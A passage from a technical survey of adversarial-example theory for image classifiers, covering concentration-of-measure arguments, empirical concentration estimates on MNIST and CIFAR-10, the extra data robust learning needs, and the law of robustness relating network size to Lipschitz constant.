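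Unequal variances weaken the argument even for Gaussian inputs. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) proves that the isoperimetric inequality still holds with ε replaced by ε/s, where s is the largest standard deviation in any direction. A half-space with its boundary perpendicular to that direction attains the bound. Suppose the inputs have a total variance of 784, as in the isotropic case, but the direction with the largest variance has a tenth of it. Then s is 8.9, and a classifier with 1% errors can keep half of the inputs at least 20.6 away from any error, compared with 2.33 for isotropic inputs.

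Gilmer and colleagues had already tried this on MNIST, using a half-space defined by a threshold on the first principal component, with 1% of the images beyond it. The average distance from a test image to this half-space was 6.59. The average distance to an error was 1.3 for a convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, and about 5.0 for an adversarially trained network with a 1.4% error rate. The second figure is probably an overestimate, because attacks do not always find the nearest error. They conclude that robustness on MNIST can improve without a lower error rate, unlike on the spheres.

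### Measuring concentration on MNIST and CIFAR-10

A more general test of the argument is to find, among sets of images with probability at least α, the one that gains the least probability when expanded to include all images within ε of it. If even that set grows to cover nearly all the probability, the distribution is concentrated, and every classifier with error rate α is vulnerable. If it hardly grows, the distribution alone does not make every such classifier vulnerable.

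Nobody can search all possible sets, and a sample of images does not reveal the full distribution. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) therefore search a restricted family of sets. For attacks that change each pixel by at most ε, they cover dense clusters of images with T boxes and take everything outside the boxes as the error set. They prove that the best set in this family approaches the true optimum as T and the sample size grow together. In practice, they search heuristically and evaluate the resulting set on separate test images.

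Prescott and colleagues instead search over half-spaces, using directions derived from the principal components. The table gives the probability of the best set each group found, before and after adding the images within ε of it.

| Data | Largest change per pixel | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Prescott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, I₇₈₄) | 1.0 | 6.2% → 89.8% | 5.2% → 26.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.2% → 7.2% | 1.3% → 1.8% |
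| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 6.1% → 17.5% | 5.2% → 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.9% → 18.1% | 5.2% → 6.3% |

The Gaussian row is a useful check because the exact answer is known. Expanding a set with probability 5% must raise its probability to at least 26.0%. Half-spaces come close to this minimum, but boxes do not. For a starting probability of 50%, Prescott and colleagues measured 84.18%, and the exact value is 84.13%.

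Trained networks do much worse than these sets. Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their estimates with a network that Madry and colleagues had trained adversarially. On CIFAR-10, attacks raised the network's error rate from 12.7% to 53.0%, while a set of similar initial size, 14.2%, grew only to 29.2%. On MNIST, attacks raised the network's error rate from 1.2% to 10.7%. This is close to the 8.3% that the boxes gave, but the half-space estimate is 1.8%, so the network was not near the limit.

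Both groups conclude that concentration cannot explain the errors of trained networks on these images. The evidence is strong because one slowly growing set is enough to show that such errors are not inevitable, and better searches can only lower the estimates, apart from sampling error. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the half-space estimates stabilized after several thousand images.

The inevitability argument also depends on how a change is measured, and it is weak under a per-pixel limit even for isotropic Gaussian inputs. If every pixel can change by 0.3, a half-space that depends on a single pixel grows from 1% to 2.1%, while one with equal weights on all 784 pixels grows from 1% to nearly 100%, because the changes add up to a shift of 8.4. Small growth under a per-pixel limit is therefore not by itself evidence that images differ from Gaussian data. Tests that limit the total length of the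 change are closer to the original theorem and gave similar results for images. On MNIST, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set that grew from 1.1% to 2.1% for changes of length 1.5, while attacks of that size succeeded on 20% of images against the most robust network they cite.

These estimates do not show that anyone can train a classifier with such well-placed errors. Constructing one whose errors are confined to a half-space requires classifying every point outside it correctly, and so knowing the true labels there. Perhaps no learning algorithm can find such a classifier from the available data.

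Both groups count an error when the classifier's answer differs from the true label of the altered image, so a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples even if two classes touch. The estimates therefore measure how tightly the inputs are packed and leave out any difficulty caused by classes lying close together. This definition of an error agrees with the usual one when the change does not alter the true label.

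Adversarial examples may come from the networks instead of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove that they exist for convolutional networks with random weights, but training could change this.

### The extra examples that robust learning needs

Even when a robust classifier exists, learning it can take many more examples than learning one that is accurate on unperturbed inputs. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for two Gaussian classes with centres θ and −θ, where θ has length √d, and a standard deviation σ in every direction. If σ is at most a small multiple of d^¼, a single labelled example (x, y) is enough to classify new inputs accurately, using yx, the example multiplied by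 its label, as the weight vector.

Suppose d = 784, σ = 3 and every entry of θ is +1 or −1. The score y w·x of a new input then has mean 784 and a standard deviation of about 279, so the classifier gets about 0.25% of inputs wrong. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Most of this sum comes from noise in the one training example. At ε = 0.25 the attack lowers the score by about 495 on average, and the error rises to about 15%. Averaging four training examples reduces the noise enough to bring the error under attack below 0.1%.

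In general, about ε²√d examples suffice for robust learning, and no algorithm can succeed with fewer than about ε²√d/log d. To prove the lower bound, Schmidt and colleagues construct an attack from the best estimate of θ given the training data. The attacker subtracts this estimate from inputs of one class and adds it to inputs of the other. Given the training data, both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can distinguish them. The attack works if no entry of the estimate exceeds ε, which holds when there are few examples.

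The lower bound is weak for inputs of MNIST's size. With one training example, d = 784 and σ = 5.3, it guarantees a 25% error only once ε reaches about 0.6. The √d gap describes how the number of examples required grows in high dimension and does not give a sample count for a 784-pixel image.

Schmidt and colleagues compare this with a Bernoulli model, in which each pixel is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class with probability ½ + τ. If τ is at least a suitable multiple of d^(−¼), one example again suffices for ordinary accuracy. It also suffices for robustness to any change smaller than 1 per pixel, because replacing each pixel with its sign undoes the change. Linear classifiers cannot take signs of pixels and still need more data to be robust.

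MNIST resembles the Bernoulli model more than the Gaussian one, since most of its pixels are almost black or almost white. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a convolutional network with fixed thresholds, which greatly reduced the number of MNIST training images the network needed for robust accuracy. The same change made no clear difference on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network fitted the altered training images completely but classified only 47% of altered test images correctly, compared with about 90% for MNIST.

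Replacing the Bernoulli classes with Gaussian classes that have the same means and covariances would lose this difference, because rounding the pixels no longer removes the attack. Whether robust learning takes extra data can therefore depend on the distribution of single pixels, even when ordinary learning is equally easy in both models.

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, point out that checking whether a prediction is stable doesn't require the true label. Training with additional unlabelled images improved robustness on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove that for both Gaussian and Bernoulli data models, more data can widen the gap in ordinary test error between robust and standard classifiers.

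### The law of robustness

Another Gaussian result relates a network's robustness to its size. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input, so a small L means that small changes to an image have little effect on the output. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves a lower bound on L for d-dimensional inputs of length about 1. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy labels with error below the noise level, its L must be at least about √(nd/p), ignoring logarithms and a factor for the noise. Keeping L constant therefore takes about nd parameters, although n are typically enough to fit the labels.

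The proof starts with one fixed function f and random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, f is nearly constant on most inputs if L is small, so it takes at least one of the two values with probability no more than about exp(−d/L²). The chance that it fits all n labels is then about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

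Bubeck and Sellke assume that the weights are not extremely large and that the inputs, or each of several clusters of inputs, satisfy a Gaussian-type isoperimetric inequality. Later papers relax both conditions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on the weights for two-layer ReLU networks, though its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate the law. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) obtains the same bound for some distributions with heavier tails than a Gaussian, under an additional condition on the model. Das and colleagues extended the law from squared loss to common classification losses, as *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports.

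A useful bound needs some assumption about the inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) studies arbitrary bounded distributions, for which the lower bound on L can be as weak as n^(1/d). With 60,000 examples, this is 1.01 for d = 784 and 2.1 for d = 15, ignoring constants. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) adds that isoperimetry improves on a generic bound only when L is below about √d (3.9 for d = 15), again ignoring constants.

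Bubeck and Sellke offer a reading for MNIST that they call highly speculative. If d is the full 784 pixels, nd is 47 million. Because digit images have a low intrinsic dimension, they instead assume an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives 0.9 to 9 million parameters. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, networks' accuracy on attacked digits jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The estimated range includes 3 million, whereas 60,000, the number of training labels, is far below it.

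The agreement is weak evidence because the choice of dimension largely determines the prediction. For a single Gaussian with unequal variances, the total variance divided by the largest variance replaces d. If the largest variance is a tenth of the total, this ratio is 10, and the predicted size falls to 600,000. The experiments also measured accuracy on attacked test images, with a limit on the change to each pixel, while the law concerns training error and the total length of the change. It is also unclear what counts as label noise in MNIST. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively use the few per cent of digits that good models misclassify.
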